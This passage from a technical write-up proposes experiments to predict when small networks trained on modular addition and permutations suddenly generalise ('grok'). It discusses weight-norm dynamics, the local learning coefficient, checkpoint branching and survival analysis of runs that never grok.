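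The number of seeds needed depends on how much the delay varies between them. To detect a 10% difference in average delay between two conditions with 80% probability, we would need about ten runs per condition if the delay varies by 8% across seeds, as it typically did for Kataria, but nearly 60 if it varies by 19%, as it did for Truong and colleagues. Using the same seeds in both conditions can reduce these numbers. Ootani recommends keeping the processor and the number of threads fixed and reporting both.

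### What to record during training

The experiment should measure the circuit's strength in a set of components chosen before training. For addition modulo 113, researchers can record all 56 frequencies at every checkpoint, which avoids the hindsight built into restricted loss. For permutations, they can likewise record the blocks that Jeong and colleagues calculated from the task. They should measure the embeddings, neurons and output weights separately, since Howe's blocked runs suggest that one part can be ready long before the network generalises.

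The weight norm and the updates should be split the same way. Let q be the size of the weights of one component, such as one frequency in the embeddings. At each step, weight decay shrinks q by a fraction ηλ, the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient. The rest of the update changes q by a fraction u, which is positive if q grows and negative if it shrinks. For small steps, log q therefore changes by about u − ηλ.

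Adding up these changes gives the component's whole history. Suppose ηλ is 0.001 and q has to grow tenfold. If u is 0.0015, the net growth is 0.0005 per step and the tenfold increase takes about 4,600 steps. If u is 0.002, it takes only about 2,300. Raising u by a third halves the time, so two seeds with similar gradients could grok at very different times. The total weight norm can't show this, because it mixes the growing components with the shrinking ones. AdamW rescales the gradient, so researchers using it should calculate u from the update the optimiser actually makes.

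### The local learning coefficient

The *local learning coefficient* can be measured without knowing the network's algorithm. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many settings of the weights give the same results. The coefficient describes how much room there is around a solution. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the solution's falls roughly as ε^ℓ, apart from a logarithmic factor, where ℓ is the coefficient.

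With a single weight w and a loss of w², the permitted range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so ℓ is 1/2. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near its minimum, and ℓ is 1/4. Making ε 10,000 times smaller narrows the range tenfold for w⁴, compared with a hundredfold for w². A low coefficient means many small changes to the weights barely affect the loss.

According to the theory, if two solutions fit n training examples equally well, a Bayesian learner should come to prefer the one with the lower coefficient, and this preference grows with ln n. Because n is the number of examples, not training steps, this gives a reason for the network to end up at one solution but doesn't predict when it will get there. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* and leave the timing to experiment.

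In one experiment, a two-layer network was trained on addition modulo 53 with 100 seeds. On average, the coefficient rose to a peak during the delay before generalisation, then fell as test accuracy rose sharply. It was calculated from the training examples alone, but it reflected a change that training accuracy did not. A standard measure of curvature also peaked before the jump in test accuracy, but it rose again after the network had generalised, while the coefficient kept falling.

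The fall fits the idea that the network moves from a complicated solution to a simpler one, but Cullen and colleagues' formulas don't confirm it. For a network of the size they used, the formulas give a coefficient of at most about 27,000 for the memorising solution and about 81,000 for a general solution that uses every neuron. These values are not directly comparable, because the first formula treats the first layer as frozen and so leaves out its weights. The evidence that the coefficient falls therefore comes from the measured curve.

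The coefficient has not yet been tested as a forecast. Its peak can be recognised only once it has begun to fall, and an average over 100 seeds can't show how long before each network's own jump the peak came. To estimate the coefficient, researchers let the weights move randomly near a checkpoint and record how much the loss rises, and the result can depend on how far and how fast the weights move. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) chose these settings by searching a grid of 25 combinations for a single seed of modular addition. A forecasting study should fix the settings beforehand and check whether the coefficient improves on a forecast from the norm and the circuit's strength.

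### Branches from one checkpoint

To find out which of these quantities matter, researchers should train several altered copies of the same checkpoint. One copy could have a stronger general circuit, another a weaker memorised part, and a third a total norm held at a new level. They should compare each with an unchanged copy and with a copy changed by the same amount in a random direction.

Some of the branches from a checkpoint should differ only in their rounding errors. If these grok 1,000 steps apart, no forecast made at that checkpoint can reliably be more precise than 1,000 steps. Repeating this at later checkpoints would show when the timing of grokking becomes settled.

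Lin and Wang needed thousands of branches for each run they examined, which takes a lot of training. They also selected their runs carefully. Of 1,000 networks trained on their first task, 177 reached at least 95% test accuracy and 105 met all their criteria for clean grokking. They used 30 of those 105. Selecting clean runs makes the effects easier to see, but the results may not apply to the other runs. An experiment on timing should choose its runs before their outcomes are known, or at least repeat the main branches on a random sample.

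### Counting slow runs and blocked runs

Some runs will not have grokked when training stops. Statisticians call such observations *censored*, meaning we know only that the event had not happened by a certain time. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that handles them (*Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, 2017).

Leaving out runs that have not grokked can reverse a result. Suppose four of five runs with one method grok, at steps 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000, and the fifth has not grokked by step 50,000. With a second method, only two of five grok by then, at steps 10,000 and 20,000. If we average only the runs that grokked, the second method looks faster, at 15,000 steps against 25,000 for the first. If we also count each unfinished run as 50,000 steps, the first method is faster, at 30,000 against 36,000.

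*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) averages grokking time over only the runs that grokked, and reports how many did. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* also gives an average that includes the runs that failed to grok. This second average depends on when training stops, so it is best to also plot the share of runs that have not yet grokked at each step.

The spread of waiting times also helps test whether networks leave the plateau by pure luck. If they did, with the same small chance at every step, the standard deviation would be about as large as the average. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) attributes differences between seeds on a related plateau to the random time it takes to find a way out. But its three runs with the same settings waited 10,867 steps on average, with a standard deviation of only 3,349. Three runs are very few, but this looks more like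 steady growth from a random starting point than like pure luck.

Finally, the experiment needs enough runs that cannot generalise to measure the false-alarm rate, including some in which the right structure still forms. For modular addition, the symmetric split that Tian and colleagues used could supply these, since it produced weak Fourier structure without grokking. If ten runs that cannot generalise produce no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper 95% limit). Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 such runs without a false alarm.

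### Three possible results

Two results would jointly favour the views that trace the algorithm back through training or treat the delay as a search for a known subspace. The first is that the general circuit's strength soon after memorisation, combined with its growth over the next few hundred steps, predicts each seed's grokking step in a blind test. The second is that strengthening the circuit in a branch of a training run brings grokking forward by the predicted amount. These results would mean that researchers had found the right quantity to measure by studying the finished network.

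The circuit might instead reach nearly full strength at about the same step in every seed, with grokking occurring only once the memorised part weakens. Branches that shrink only the memorised part should then grok early, which would favour the view that a circuit needing less weight norm displaces a memorising one. If grokking time depended only on the total norm, and not on how that norm is divided among the components, the better explanation would be that shrinking weights determine when the network groks.

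The remaining possibility is that the circuit's early strength predicts little about when a network groks, because seeds differ mainly in how fast gradient descent builds the circuit. Theories that derive the delay from how features are learned would gain support if researchers could calculate that rate from the initial weights and training examples, and use it to forecast the grokking step before the circuit is visible. Researchers would then need the finished algorithm only to check that the predicted features had formed.
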